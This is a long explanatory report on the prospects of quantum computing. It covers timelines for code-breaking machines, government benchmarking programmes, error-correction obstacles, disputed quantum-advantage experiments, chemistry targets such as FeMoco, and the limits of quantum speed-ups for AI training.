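Other forecasts of a code-breaking machine fall mostly in the 2030s. Project Eleven (2026), a company that sells post-quantum tools for cryptocurrencies, models a baseline date of 2033, an optimistic date of 2030 and a pessimistic date of 2042. In August 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, cited Metaculus forecasts, which also predate the 2026 papers, with a median of 2040 and about a 20% chance by the end of 2030. According to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum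 benchmarking*, the US Government Accountability Office reports that most industry experts expect a code-breaking machine eventually, possibly as soon as the 2030s.

Scott Aaronson, who has spent two decades criticising exaggerated claims about quantum computing, became more optimistic in November 2025. He wrote on his blog that it was "a live possibility" that a fault-tolerant quantum computer would run Shor's algorithm before the American presidential election in November 2028. He later explained that factoring a very small number such as 15 would count, so his statement is compatible with Gidney's view that a machine able to break RSA-2048 is unlikely by 2030. Wide use would come later still, and Rick Stevens forecast in 2023 that it was 15 to 20 years away.

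### Government programmes

DARPA, the American defence research agency, is testing whether anyone can build an industrially useful quantum computer by 2033, meaning one whose computational value exceeds its cost. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative has three stages:

1. In Stage A, a company describes a plausible machine and can receive up to $1 million.
2. In Stage B, it produces a detailed development plan, including the risks and the prototypes needed to reduce them, for up to $15 million.
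3. In Stage C, a government team tests whether the machine can be built and would work as designed, for up to $300 million.

By October 2026 six companies were in Stage C: Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft and PsiQuantum. DARPA lists Quantinuum and QuEra in Stage B and Google in Stage A. The stages don't rank the companies, because companies joined at different times and drop off the list while they wait for a new contract. Reaching Stage C means that DARPA's reviewers found a company's plan credible enough to test, not that its machine works. IonQ, for example, says the testing of its systems runs through 2029.

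DARPA's estimate is the most optimistic of the official ones. In March, DARPA (2026) said it "now seems likely" that someone will build such a computer by 2033, though it couldn't tell who. It reasons that different designs face different obstacles, so one can fail without the others failing. If six companies each had an independent 15% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 62%. But their chances aren't fully independent, because all six need investors and customers, and all six would fail if large quantum systems had some unknown kind of noise that error correction couldn't handle.

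The US Department of Energy has set an earlier and smaller target of 100 logical qubits running 100,000 "hard" operations by late 2028. The target is part of its Q Competition, which is worth up to $215 million according to OKDiario's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits*. IBM (2026) reports that its own best result is 70 logical qubits and 438 hard operations. Neither IBM nor Oak Ridge defines hard operations precisely, but they are probably T gates. The Quantum Insider's *IBM and University of Chicago Demonstrate Verified Logical Quantum Computation* (2026) reports 468 T gates for the July experiment with 70 logical qubits.

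Going from 438 operations to 100,000 in about two years would require doubling the number about every three months. Starling's 100 million operations would then require another thousandfold increase within a year, if IBM counts them in the same way. Steady improvement is unlikely to produce such growth, which would take a change from circuits that mostly detect errors to a machine that corrects them as it runs. That change can bring a sudden jump because each increase in code distance multiplies the length of the calculation the machine can run.

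### Whether errors will keep falling as codes grow

The case for a large quantum computer around 2030 rests on four premises. Errors must keep falling as error-correcting codes grow, logical gates must become about as reliable as storage, engineers must be able to wire, cool and control thousands of qubits or more, and funding must continue. If each had an 80% chance, independently of the others, a single company would have a 41% chance of meeting all four.

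The strongest evidence is on errors. Teams using superconducting circuits (in the United States and China), neutral atoms and trapped ions have all crossed the error-correction threshold. Google's Willow cut its error rate by a factor of about 2 for each step in code distance, and Quantinuum's Helios by about 12. Resource estimates have also fallen, some of them based on circuits that AI helped to design, so a machine of a given quality can do more.

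The largest full code on either Helios or Willow had distance 7. An error rate of 10^-10 would need distance 17 on Helios or 51 on Willow. IBM relies on its gross code, which takes 288 physical qubits, more than twice as many as its Loon processor has.

Rare bursts of errors, like the hourly ones on Google's 72-qubit chip, could also matter more on larger machines. If their frequency grows in proportion to the number of qubits, a machine with the 900,000 qubits of Gidney's design would have three or four bursts every second. Engineers would have to prevent most of them or design the error-correcting code to tolerate them.

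### Kalai's argument about correlated noise

Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has argued since the 2000s that large quantum computers will never work. Error correction works because many independent failures rarely happen together. In one of his arguments, Kalai conjectures that strongly entangled qubits, whose states can't be described separately, also have correlated errors.

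A made-up example shows how much damage correlated failures could do. Suppose a distance-7 code has 100 qubits, each of which fails in 0.1% of cycles. The code can correct any three failures. If the failures are independent, four or more occur together in about four cycles per million. Now suppose that failures come only in bursts of ten, and that a burst occurs in 1% of cycles. Each qubit still fails 0.1% of the time, so tests of single qubits would give the same results, but four or more failures occur together about 2,600 times as often. A larger code would help only if it could correct a whole burst, and Kalai expects bursts to grow with the system.

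His other main argument, in *The Argument Against Quantum Computers* (2019), is about computational power and has three steps. Small quantum devices with a fixed level of noise are so weak computationally that an ordinary computer can approximate their results. Making a good error-correcting code is harder than outperforming an ordinary computer. Such devices therefore can't produce good codes, and engineers will never push the noise low enough to start error correction. Most physicists accept the mathematics of the first step for some models of noise but reject the conclusion, because they see no reason why the noise in each gate should have a fixed minimum.

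Recent experiments count heavily against the second argument. Willow's logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as its best physical one, which Kalai had said would not happen. He urged caution about Google's claims and suggested that they might reflect errors of method. His criticism should be taken seriously because he has examined Google's earlier data in detail, but it has become harder to defend as other groups, using quite different hardware, have also found that larger codes have fewer errors.

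The evidence on correlated noise is also against him, though it is less conclusive. If errors synchronised strongly in entangled states, error rates should stop falling as codes grow, but on Helios they fell about as fast as the theory of independent errors predicts. The IBM experiment ran 2,415 two-qubit operations on 70 logical qubits, and its effective logical error rates were a tenth of the physical ones. Google's bursts are real correlated errors, but they seem to come from a hardware fault rather than from entanglement, since redesigning the chip reduced them. An older Google chip had an error floor near 10^-6, which the team linked to high-energy particles, and the redesign lowered it to about 10^-10.

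Kalai's conjecture could still hold for much larger systems. Nobody has entangled a thousand logical qubits, and only a machine of that size can rule out noise that first appears at that size. But the conjecture once predicted trouble at sizes experimenters have now passed, so it deserves less weight than it did ten years ago.

### Whether logical gates can match storage

The error rate of Helios's logical gates was less than twice that of its storage, which is encouraging, but the test covered only Clifford gates. A large machine also has to produce millions of magic states while correcting errors in everything else, and nobody has yet run a long program that combines all the parts.

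IBM's error rate with 70 logical qubits is still far above what Starling needs. If the physical error rate was about 0.1% (10^-3), an error rate ten times lower is about 10^-4. Starling needs about 10^-8, which is 10,000 times lower than that.

Gates between modules are another weak point. IBM connects chips with microwave cables called l-couplers, which transferred quantum states with 99.3% fidelity in 2026. The target is 99.9%, so the error has to fall to a seventh of its present level. Because Starling will consist of many modules, poor links could limit the whole machine even if each chip works well. Kookaburra is apparently late and magic state distillation is due only in 2028, so IBM has little time to absorb a delay, and a slip of a year or two would be unsurprising.

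### Wiring, cooling and control

Superconducting qubits need cables, which carry heat into a refrigerator that has to stay within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero. The Nighthawk chip has 120 qubits and 218 tunable couplers, the circuits that switch the connections between qubits on and off. If each qubit and each coupler needs one control line, the chip needs 338 control lines, plus the lines that read out the results.

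The gross code needs more control lines. Each qubit connects to six others, and two qubits share each connection, so there are three couplers and four control lines per qubit. Storing Starling's 200 logical qubits at 24 physical qubits each takes 4,800 physical qubits, and so about 19,000 lines. The parts that perform logic and make magic states would add to these totals.

IBM has made progress on space and cooling. In August 2026 it joined two refrigerator modules and cooled them to below 15 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero. Each module has up to 12 times the wiring space of IBM's most widely used systems, according to IBM (2026), and should hold thousands of qubits by the time Starling arrives. At that density, a few modules could be enough.

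Control is less advanced. The usual electronics sit outside the refrigerator at room temperature, with cables running to the chips. Electronics that work inside the refrigerator would remove many of the cables, but they give off heat, and the nearby qubits can't tolerate much of it. IBM's *Hardware for useful quantum computing* says that its cold control chips are still in development, and so is the low-loss wiring layer that its error-correcting code needs to connect distant qubits. In August IBM completed its purchase of HRL Laboratories, a research company with experience in quantum computing and electronics, which may speed up this work.

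The best published evidence that cold control can work comes from silicon qubits, which are a different kind of qubit. In *Spin-qubit control with a milli-kelvin CMOS chip* (2025), Samuel Bartee and colleagues put a control chip right beside silicon qubits and found almost no loss in gate quality. This shows that the heat and electrical noise from a control chip need not ruin a qubit. But the test used only a few qubits, so it doesn't show that one refrigerator could cool the electronics for thousands of them.

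Other designs replace the wiring problem with different ones. Ions and neutral atoms need few or no wires of their own, but they need lasers and precise movement, and their cycles are much longer. Quantinuum would have to go from 98 ions to about 30,000, the number it estimates it needs for 100 very reliable logical qubits. IonQ plans an even larger increase, to two million qubits by the end of 2030. If its current machine, Superion 256, has 256 qubits as the name suggests, that number would have to double every four months. No quantum computing company has sustained a rate close to that for four years.

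### Whether the money will last

Funding for quantum computing looks secure for the next few years. IBM plans to spend more than $10 billion on it over five years, and the US government has proposed a $1 billion award for a quantum chip factory. IBM's budget is only about 0.2% of what the world spends on AI data centres and chips, so funding on this scale could continue without an economic boom.

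Much of the public money is conditional, though. The factory award is so far only a letter of intent, and IonQ's agreement with DARPA depends on future budgets. Some companies have already given up. The Japanese firm NEC, which made the first superconducting qubit in 1999, recently abandoned its eight-qubit machine, according to OKDiario.

Private funding will eventually depend on customers. IBM's next goal is to show an effect on industry by 2028, a year before Starling is due, but Vellante thinks that effect is still years away. The first fault-tolerant machines could work as planned and still fail DARPA's test if few customers have a problem worth the cost of running them.

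## Which problems a quantum computer solves faster

Quantum advantage means that a quantum computer does a defined task that no available classical computer can do in practical time. Announcements of it often come with claims that the result is also verifiable and useful. But an experiment can beat every classical simulation and still produce output that nobody can check or use, as most early experiments did.

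### Sampling experiments

The early claims came mainly from random circuit sampling. A quantum computer runs a random sequence of gates and measures its qubits, which gives a string of 0s and 1s. Interference makes some strings more likely than others, and the task is to produce strings with those probabilities. In 2019 Google's 53-qubit chip did this in 200 seconds, and Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years. But that estimate assumed a particular classical algorithm. Other teams cut the classical time to days, then hours, then minutes, and eventually produced better samples faster than the chip had, according to *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026).

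Circuits that are harder to simulate classically are also harder to check, because checking requires the correct probabilities from a classical simulation. In *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*, Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 61 qubits of a Nighthawk chip to produce a million samples in 19 seconds. They estimate that the Frontier supercomputer would need more than a century for the same task. The fidelity, which measures how close the result is to the ideal on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.002. A zettaflop computer running at peak speed could do the estimated 1.2 × 10^27 operations of the classical simulation in two weeks.

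### The IBM and Chicago experiment

*Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that IBM and the University of Chicago designed to be hard to simulate but possible to verify. The team starts with a random circuit of Clifford gates. An ordinary computer can simulate this circuit, so the team can measure its fidelity. Extra qubits check for errors, and the team discards every run where a check finds one. It then adds T gates, which make the circuit hard to simulate, but only in places where they don't disturb the checks. The checks still catch the same errors, so the fidelity measured without the T gates, after a small correction, gives a lower bound on the fidelity with them.

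The version IBM announced in July had 70 logical qubits and 468 T gates. It produced 2,051 samples in about 16 minutes, with a fidelity of at least 0.284. Jay Gambetta, director of IBM Research, said that we were ["firmly in the quantum advantage era"](IBM).

In August 2026, Manabe, Gu and Pan calculated the exact probabilities of all 2,051 strings in 37 minutes on 256 H100 GPUs (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*).

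The qubits formed a line, and the circuit was 70 layers of gates deep. Simulating all the qubits together, step by step in time, would require tracking 2^70 numbers. Manabe's team instead worked along the line from one end to the other, which required only 2^35. The team estimates that the same chips could produce samples as good as IBM's in about 11 minutes, less time than the quantum computer needed, which undercuts the claim of advantage. The exact probabilities also suggested that IBM's samples were about as good as IBM had said, which supports the method of verification.

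The three then joined Martiel's team for a revised experiment, which arranged 64 qubits in a ring so that there was no end from which a simulation could start. The experiment used 314 T gates and produced 1,389 samples in 14.5 minutes, with a fidelity of at least 0.349. In November, Qiu and colleagues produced the same number of samples in about the same time on eight H200 chips, with a fidelity of at least 0.908.

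The ring was easier to simulate than its 314 T gates suggest, because the checks left few places for T gates early in the circuit. The last ten of its 73 layers contain 278 of them. A T gate near the end has little time to affect other qubits, so it adds little classical work. Better checks can therefore make a circuit of this design easier to simulate, but Qiu's team found counterexamples, so this is not a general rule.

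Within a week of that reply, IBM posted a circuit with 35 T gates in its first half. Its certified fidelity is lower, at 0.162, but the best plan Qiu's team found for simulating it needs a table of 2^61 numbers. That would fill 18 exabytes, about 30 times the memory of the 20-zettaflop AI machine projected for 2030. A better plan may exist, as it did for the earlier circuits.

The July circuit therefore no longer shows quantum advantage, but its latest successor may. IBM's promise that others would confirm an advantage by the end of 2026 looks less likely to be kept than it did in July. The verification is real, but it depends on assumptions about the hardware's noise, including that T gates add none, and an outsider who has only the samples can't repeat it.

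Manabe and colleagues describe random circuit sampling as a benchmark that isn't meant for end users, so it doesn't meet the test of usefulness. But Greene (2026), in *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'*, reported that scientists presented three experiments on IBM's machine as useful computations. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) gives an estimate of a million to a billion quantum operations for the first practical uses, such as certified random numbers and some physics simulations, and a billion to a trillion for chemistry, materials science and optimisation.

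### Exponential and quadratic speed-ups

A quantum speed-up describes how much more slowly the work grows on a quantum computer than on a classical one as a problem gets bigger. Shor's algorithm has an exponential speed-up over the simplest classical methods, so its advantage quickly becomes enormous as the problem grows. Grover's algorithm has only a quadratic speed-up, which reduces the number of steps to about the square root of the classical number.

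Grover's algorithm works by raising the amplitude of the right answer. Suppose that one of four inputs passes a test:

1. The computer gives each input an amplitude of 1/2.
2. It applies the test in a form that flips the sign of the passing input's amplitude, to −1/2. The average of the four amplitudes is now 1/4.
3. It reflects every amplitude about that average. The three amplitudes of 1/2 become 0, and the −1/2 becomes 1.

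A measurement now gives the right input with certainty after a single test, while an ordinary computer might need three. With more inputs, the computer repeats steps 2 and 3. For a million inputs, the right input's amplitude starts at 0.001 and grows by about 0.002 per repetition at first, getting close to 1 after about 785 repetitions. Further repetitions would make the amplitude shrink again.

Extra machines speed up Grover's algorithm less than they speed up an ordinary search. Dividing a list among a thousand ordinary processors makes the search a thousand times faster, but dividing it among a thousand quantum computers makes it only about 32 times faster, because the time Grover's algorithm takes is proportional to the square root of the list's length.

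### Crossover times against a zettaflop computer

Suppose that each trial solution takes 1,000 FLOP to test, so a zettaflop computer tests 10^18 a second, and that a quantum computer tests 10,000 a second. If the quantum computer needs M trials where the zettaflop computer needs M², they take equally long when M / 10^4 = M² / 10^18, so M is 10^14. At 10,000 trials a second, that takes 10^10 seconds, or about 320 years. The table also gives the crossover time for a quantum computer that tests one solution a second.

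| Speed-up | Classical trials | Crossover at 10,000 quantum trials a second | Crossover at one quantum trial a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | M² | 320 years | 32 billion years |
| Cubic | M³ | 17 minutes | 32 years |
| Quartic | M⁴ | 5 seconds | 12 days |

The slower rate is more realistic. At 10 microseconds per gate, running 10,000 trials a second leaves time for only ten gates in a row, while one 16-bit multiplication takes about 200. If half of the 1,000 operations are multiplications, doing them one after another takes about a second. Both columns also assume that the classical search divides perfectly among all the chips, which favours the zettaflop computer.

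With an exponential speed-up, the quantum computer is still faster on large enough problems, even at the slower rate of one trial a second. If it needs n³ trials and the zettaflop computer needs 2^n, the quantum computer becomes faster at n = 79, a problem it solves in about six days. At n = 100, it takes 12 days and the zettaflop computer takes 40,000 years.

Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, reached a similar conclusion using much less powerful classical computers for comparison. They assumed 170 microseconds per Toffoli gate and a trial that takes 100 of these gates on the quantum computer or 33 nanoseconds on one classical core. With a quadratic speed-up, the quantum computer would be faster than one core on runs longer than 2.4 hours, but faster than 3,000 cores only on runs longer than about a year. By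 their formula, a quartic speed-up would reduce the threshold against 3,000 cores to 20 seconds.

Faster gates help a lot, because the crossover time for a quadratic speed-up is proportional to the square of the gate time. With the 15-microsecond gates assumed in Google's 2026 design for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, the crossover time would fall from a year to under three days. Against a zettaflop computer, it would rise again to about 700,000 years, counting each gate as one FLOP.

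*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) calculates how much arithmetic each trial could contain if a quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits had to beat a single classical chip within about two weeks. A quadratic speed-up allows 0.2 of a 16-bit operation per trial, which is too little for any real problem. A cubic speed-up allows 45,800 operations and a quartic one 2.8 million. Against a zettaflop computer, which is nearly two million times as fast as that chip, the cubic allowance would fall to about 34 operations and the quartic to about 23,000. For trials of 1,000 operations, only the quartic speed-up would still let the quantum computer win within two weeks.

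A quantum computer would also be slowed by reading data. Hoefler's team estimates that its quantum computer could read a gigabit a second, so loading a terabyte would take over two hours, compared with less than a second for the classical chip. That is too slow for searching ordinary databases. The team also expects no practical advantage from current quantum algorithms in weather and climate simulation. It thinks the best candidates are problems that need little data and offer an exponential speed-up, above all in chemistry and materials science.

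### Why some molecules are hard to simulate

Chemists need very accurate energies to predict how fast a reaction goes. An error of one kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard for "chemical accuracy", changes the predicted rate about fivefold at room temperature.

Electrons repel one another, so an exact calculation can't treat them separately. It needs an amplitude for every way of distributing them among the available orbitals. In most molecules one arrangement dominates, and classical methods such as coupled-cluster theory start from it and add corrections. FeMoco, the nitrogen-fixing cluster, is harder because the outer electrons of its seven iron atoms and one molybdenum atom have many arrangements with nearly the same energy, and no single one is a good starting point.

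One common model of FeMoco has 54 electrons in 54 orbitals, which can be arranged in about 4 × 10^30 ways. A zettaflop computer would take about 120 years to do one operation on each arrangement. A quantum computer can represent them all with 108 qubits, two per orbital, but needs many more qubits for the calculation itself.

The quantum method, phase estimation, works because a state's amplitudes rotate at a speed proportional to its energy. The computer simulates this rotation and measures its speed with the same Fourier transform that Shor's algorithm uses. It needs a starting state that resembles the one the chemist wants. If the resemblance gives each run a 1% chance of finding the right energy, the calculation takes about 100 runs.

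### Estimates for FeMoco

In 2017 researchers at ETH Zurich and Microsoft estimated that simulating FeMoco would take about 10^14 T gates. By 2021 a Google-led team had reduced the requirement for a larger model, with 76 orbitals, to about 32 billion Toffoli gates on 2,200 logical qubits. A machine with four million physical qubits would finish that computation in just under four days, given the same error rate and cycle time that Gidney assumed for RSA. Methods published in 2025 cut the work for iron-sulphur clusters at least fourfold.

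Denser error-correcting codes could also reduce the number of qubits. The Pinnacle design uses 64 physical qubits per logical qubit, so 2,200 logical qubits would take about 140,000 physical qubits, not counting those that make magic states. But even with a fourfold saving, the FeMoco calculation needs about 8 billion Toffoli gates, more than Gidney's attack on RSA-2048. IBM's planned Blue Jay would be too small to run it.

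Classical methods have also improved. In January 2026, Garnet Chan's group at Caltech reported calculating the lowest energy of the 76-orbital model of FeMoco to chemical accuracy on classical computers. If that result holds, the best-known test case for quantum chemistry can be solved without a quantum computer. Quantum computers could still help with the other states FeMoco passes through as it reacts, and with checking the classical error estimates.

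The exponential advantage in chemistry is also less certain than Hoefler's team suggests. Phase estimation needs a good starting state, and a classical method that supplies one may already be accurate enough to give the energy. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) notes that finding a system's lowest-energy state is thought to be hard in general even for quantum computers. It presents a stronger case for a quantum advantage in simulating how a quantum system cools to a local minimum, where small changes no longer lower its energy. A quantum computer can do this efficiently, but a classical one can't unless a widely believed conjecture is false.

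AI methods compete with quantum computers mostly on more ordinary molecules. Many are trained on millions of calculations and then predict energies far faster, but they reproduce the errors in those calculations, which tend to be large for metal clusters like FeMoco. Other AI methods represent the electrons' amplitudes with a neural network and adjust it to lower the energy. These need no training examples, but nothing guarantees that the network can represent the right answer. A quantum computer could supply accurate training data for the first kind of model.

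### The Energy Department's eight problems

In October 2026 the US Department of Energy published eight problems for judging whether a fault-tolerant quantum computer is scientifically relevant. The table is based on The Vanguard USA's *DOE names 8 problems to judge fault-tolerant quantum systems* and lists each reported target beside the problem it fits best.

| Field | Problem | Example target |
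|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | reaction mechanisms in complex systems | – |
| Chemistry | reaction dynamics in complex systems | – |
| Materials | equilibrium and ground states of quantum materials | energy of the doped Fermi-Hubbard model |
| Materials | materials out of equilibrium or in extreme environments | how a fusion reactor's wall material slows particles |
| Subatomic physics | dynamics of strongly interacting matter | – |
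| Subatomic physics | matter at high density | – |
| Subatomic physics | nuclear structure and interactions | rates of a rare, so far unobserved kind of radioactive decay |
| Applied mathematics | linear systems and partial differential equations | a turbulent fluid flow |

The department will use the list to guide its Q Competition, which offers $100 million to teams that demonstrate at least 100 logical qubits, with bonuses for 150 and 200. Those machines would be far too small for the FeMoco calculation, so the target problems have to be smaller.

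The Fermi-Hubbard model is probably the most realistic early target. It describes electrons that hop between the points of a grid and whose energy rises when two share a point. Physicists study it partly to understand high-temperature superconductors. Each point needs two qubits, so an 11-by-11 grid needs 242. QuEra says its planned Libra machine, with 256 logical qubits and an error rate of one in a million, could handle this kind of model in 2028. QuEra hasn't built the machine yet, and that error rate allows about a million operations before an error is expected, or only about 4,000 for each of the 242 qubits.

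Simulating fluid flow looks less promising. Hoefler's team lists turbulent fluid dynamics among the problems where current quantum algorithms are unlikely to help, and reading out a complete flow would cancel much of any speed-up. A quantum computer might still help if an engineer needs only one number, such as the total drag.

The department requires comparisons with the best classical methods, but *Quantum Genesis Priority Applications* (Ivezic, 2026) points out that the problems have no public benchmarks. A problem such as "a turbulent fluid flow" could be easy or impossible, depending on its size and the accuracy required. The exchange over IBM's circuits was informative because anyone could download the exact circuits and try to beat them. *A Framework for Quantum Advantage* (2025) recommends published data, open leaderboards and standard problems chosen with experts in classical computing.

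### Optimisation

Optimisation means finding the best of many possible solutions, such as the shortest set of delivery routes. For most such problems, the proven quantum speed-up is at most quadratic. Babbush and colleagues calculated that a quantum version of simulated annealing, a method that improves a solution through small random changes, would take 320 days to overtake a single classical core on a problem with 512 variables. Good classical programs also rarely have to search every possibility, because they exploit patterns in the problem and a good solution is often enough.

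Decoded quantum interferometry offers a much larger speed-up on at least one problem. Stephen Jordan and colleagues, mostly at Google, published it in *Nature* in 2025. Their main example is the problem of finding a polynomial that takes allowed values at as many points as possible. The arithmetic wraps around at a prime number, and half of all values are allowed at each point.

If the polynomial has one adjustable coefficient for every ten points, a classical program can choose the coefficients to satisfy a tenth of the points. About half of the remaining 90% will be satisfied by chance, bringing the total to about 55%. Jordan's team knew of no efficient classical method that does better, while the quantum algorithm satisfies about 72%.

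The algorithm gives better polynomials larger amplitudes, so a measurement is likely to return a good one. To prepare those amplitudes, it must solve a decoding problem like the one a disc player solves when it corrects for scratches. The speed-up comes from the fast decoders that already exist for these polynomials.

A later paper from Google estimated that a quantum computer could use about 5.7 million Toffoli gates to solve a version of the problem that would take more than 10^23 classical trials. At 15 microseconds per gate, the quantum computer would take about a minute and a half. A zettaflop computer would need at least 28 hours if each trial took 1,000 FLOP. The problem is a good candidate for a verifiable quantum advantage because anyone can check the answer by counting the points it satisfies. However, nobody has shown that the answer is useful, and a better classical method could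 still remove the advantage.

The method seems to need problems with a lot of mathematical structure. Anschuetz, Gamarnik and Lu found evidence in 2025 that it has no advantage on a standard family of random optimisation problems, because its decoding step is too weak there. Routing deliveries and scheduling work have no known structure of the right kind, so companies with those problems will probably gain more from better classical software.

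## Quantum computers and AI

The usual argument that quantum computers will speed up AI has three premises: training is mostly linear algebra, quantum computers do linear algebra exponentially faster, and they can load the data and read out the answer efficiently. The first is true, because nearly all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. The second holds only under strict conditions, and the third is mostly false for the text that language models learn from.

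### The HHL algorithm

The second premise comes from an algorithm that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009, now known as HHL. It solves Ax = b, where A is a matrix, b is a list of known numbers and x is the list of unknowns. An ordinary computer needs at least N steps to write down N unknowns. HHL stores the unknowns as amplitudes, so a billion of them fit in 30 qubits, and its running time can grow as slowly as the logarithm of N.

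Take the equations 1.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.5x + 1.5y = 0. Their matrix doubles the list (1, 1) and leaves the list (1, −1) unchanged. HHL uses such patterns in three steps:

1. It splits b into the patterns and finds how much A stretches each one, using the phase estimation method from quantum chemistry. Here b is (1, 0), which is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1).
2. It divides each pattern's amplitude by its stretch factor, which gives a quarter of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). This step sometimes fails, and the computer then has to start again.
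3. It recombines the patterns into the solution, (0.75, −0.25).

The computer holds a qubit whose amplitudes are in the ratio 3 to −1, but it never displays the two numbers themselves. Measuring the qubit gives 0 nine times out of ten.

In *Read the Fine Print* (2015), Scott Aaronson set out four conditions for an exponential speed-up. The computer must be able to load b quickly and apply A quickly, which for A usually means that each row is mostly zeros. A must not stretch some patterns far more than others, because the running time grows with the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest. The user must also want only a summary of x, such as an average, because reading all N entries takes at least about N runs. Aaronson found only one application that anyone had worked out from start to finish, calculating the radar echo of a complicated shape, and even there a classical method might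 have been as fast.

Training a language model fits these conditions badly. The model's matrices have few zeros, and it applies nonlinear functions between multiplications, while quantum gates act linearly on amplitudes. Training also needs every number in the answer. At a million runs a second, a quantum computer would take at least about 12 days to read out changes to a trillion parameters, while Llama 3's training updated all the model's parameters every few seconds.

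HHL runs on small machines. Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran it on error-corrected logical qubits, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026). The largest trial in the same work ran an optimisation algorithm on 12 logical qubits. The team did not show that the full computation was fault-tolerant.

### Loading the data

A quantum computer that performs a million operations a second and reads one token per operation would take about 174 days to read Llama 3's roughly 15 trillion training tokens once. A zettaflop computer at 40% utilisation could finish the entire training run in 26 hours.

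One token per operation is an optimistic assumption, since Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and each therefore takes 17 bits. At one bit per operation, reading the data once would take eight years. Reading many bits in parallel, at the gigabit a second that Hoefler's team assumed for a machine with 10,000 logical qubits, would cut that to three days. But measurement destroys the loaded state, so an algorithm that needs a thousand runs would have to load the data a thousand times, which would take eight years even at the faster rate.

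A quantum random-access memory, or QRAM, would let a quantum computer look up many stored items in superposition. Nobody has built one of useful size. Samuel Jaques and Arthur Rattew argued in *QRAM: A Survey and Critique* (2023) that the known designs would probably take a lot of resources at large scale, because every memory cell needs working hardware. A fair test would therefore compare a QRAM with an ordinary computer that has as many processors as the QRAM has cells, and that computer could also process the data very quickly.

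### Speed-ups that disappeared

Some supposed quantum speed-ups came from generous assumptions about loading data. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products that was exponentially faster than any known classical one. Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate working with Aaronson, tried to prove that no classical algorithm could match it, but in 2018 found one that did.

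The quantum algorithm needs its table of customers and products stored in a tree of running totals, from which it can prepare amplitudes quickly. Tang realised that the same tree lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random, with probabilities proportional to their squares. Customers' tastes overlap, so the table contains only a few underlying patterns. The computer can find them from a small sample of rows and columns, without reading the rest.

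Tang and others extended this approach to clustering data, finding its main patterns, and solving some systems of linear equations. These classical algorithms have large overheads, so few people would use them in practice. But they reduced the quantum advantage on those tasks from exponential to polynomial. They don't work on large sparse systems with many patterns, where HHL keeps its advantage if it meets Aaronson's other conditions.

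*AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) reports a 2026 proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The theorem rules out another kind of speed-up, because it implies that a quantum algorithm can read its input exponentially fewer times than a classical one only if the problem has structure, such as the repeating pattern that Shor's algorithm finds. Human language has plenty of structure, but nobody has shown that it has the kind that would allow such a saving.

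### Barren plateaus

Another approach is to train a quantum circuit directly. A quantum neural network has gates that each rotate a qubit by an adjustable angle, and training nudges the angles in whichever direction reduces the error.

In *Barren Plateaus in Quantum Neural Network Training Landscapes* (2018), Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed that in large random circuits, changing any one angle barely changes the error. For n qubits, the typical slope shrinks roughly as 2^(−n/2), and distinguishing a slope that small from the randomness of measurement takes about 2^n runs. With 50 qubits, finding which way to turn one angle would take about 1.1 × 10^15 runs, or 36 years at a million runs per second.

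More structured circuits can avoid the plateau. But Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued in *Does Provable Absence of Barren Plateaus Imply Classical Simulability?* (2023) that the same structure often lets an ordinary computer simulate the circuit, sometimes using initial quantum measurements. A quantum circuit also generally needs separate runs to find the slope for each angle, while an ordinary network gets all its slopes from one backward pass.

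### Where quantum learning helps

The best-established advantage is in learning about quantum systems. Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues proved in *Quantum Advantage in Learning from Experiments* (2022) that a quantum computer can learn some properties of a quantum system from exponentially fewer experiments than conventional measurement needs. It stores two copies of a state and measures them together, which reveals relationships that separate measurements destroy. The team demonstrated this with up to 40 superconducting qubits. The data are already quantum states, so the loading problem doesn't arise. This could help physicists study materials or improve sensors, but it doesn't help with learning from text.

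In 2025, Laura Lewis, Dar Gilboa and McClean proved that a quantum algorithm can learn certain periodic functions of classical data exponentially faster than the gradient methods used to train neural networks. But the algorithm needs its examples in superposition, so an ordinary dataset would first have to be converted into that form.

*Exponential Quantum Advantage in Processing Massive Classical Data* (2026), by Haimeng Zhao and colleagues, deals with loading data more directly. The quantum computer reads ordinary examples one at a time, uses each to rotate its qubits slightly and then discards it. The team proved that a small quantum computer can classify data this way, and that any classical machine would need exponentially more memory to do equally well. In numerical tests on film reviews and gene activity in cells, fewer than 60 logical qubits were enough.

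This is probably the strongest theoretical case for quantum machine learning on ordinary data. But the quantum computer saves memory, which data centres have plenty of, and it still has to read every example, which it does slowly.

Quantum computers could also help AI by calculating molecular energies for ordinary models to learn from. The time each calculation takes limits the size of the dataset. The 2021 design needed four days for FeMoco, and at that rate a thousand energies would take more than ten years. The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study* gives a newer estimate of about 340 million Toffoli gates, down from 50 trillion in 2017. The new estimate is also far below the 8 billion implied by the fourfold reduction from the 2021 design, perhaps because it refers to the smaller model of FeMoco.

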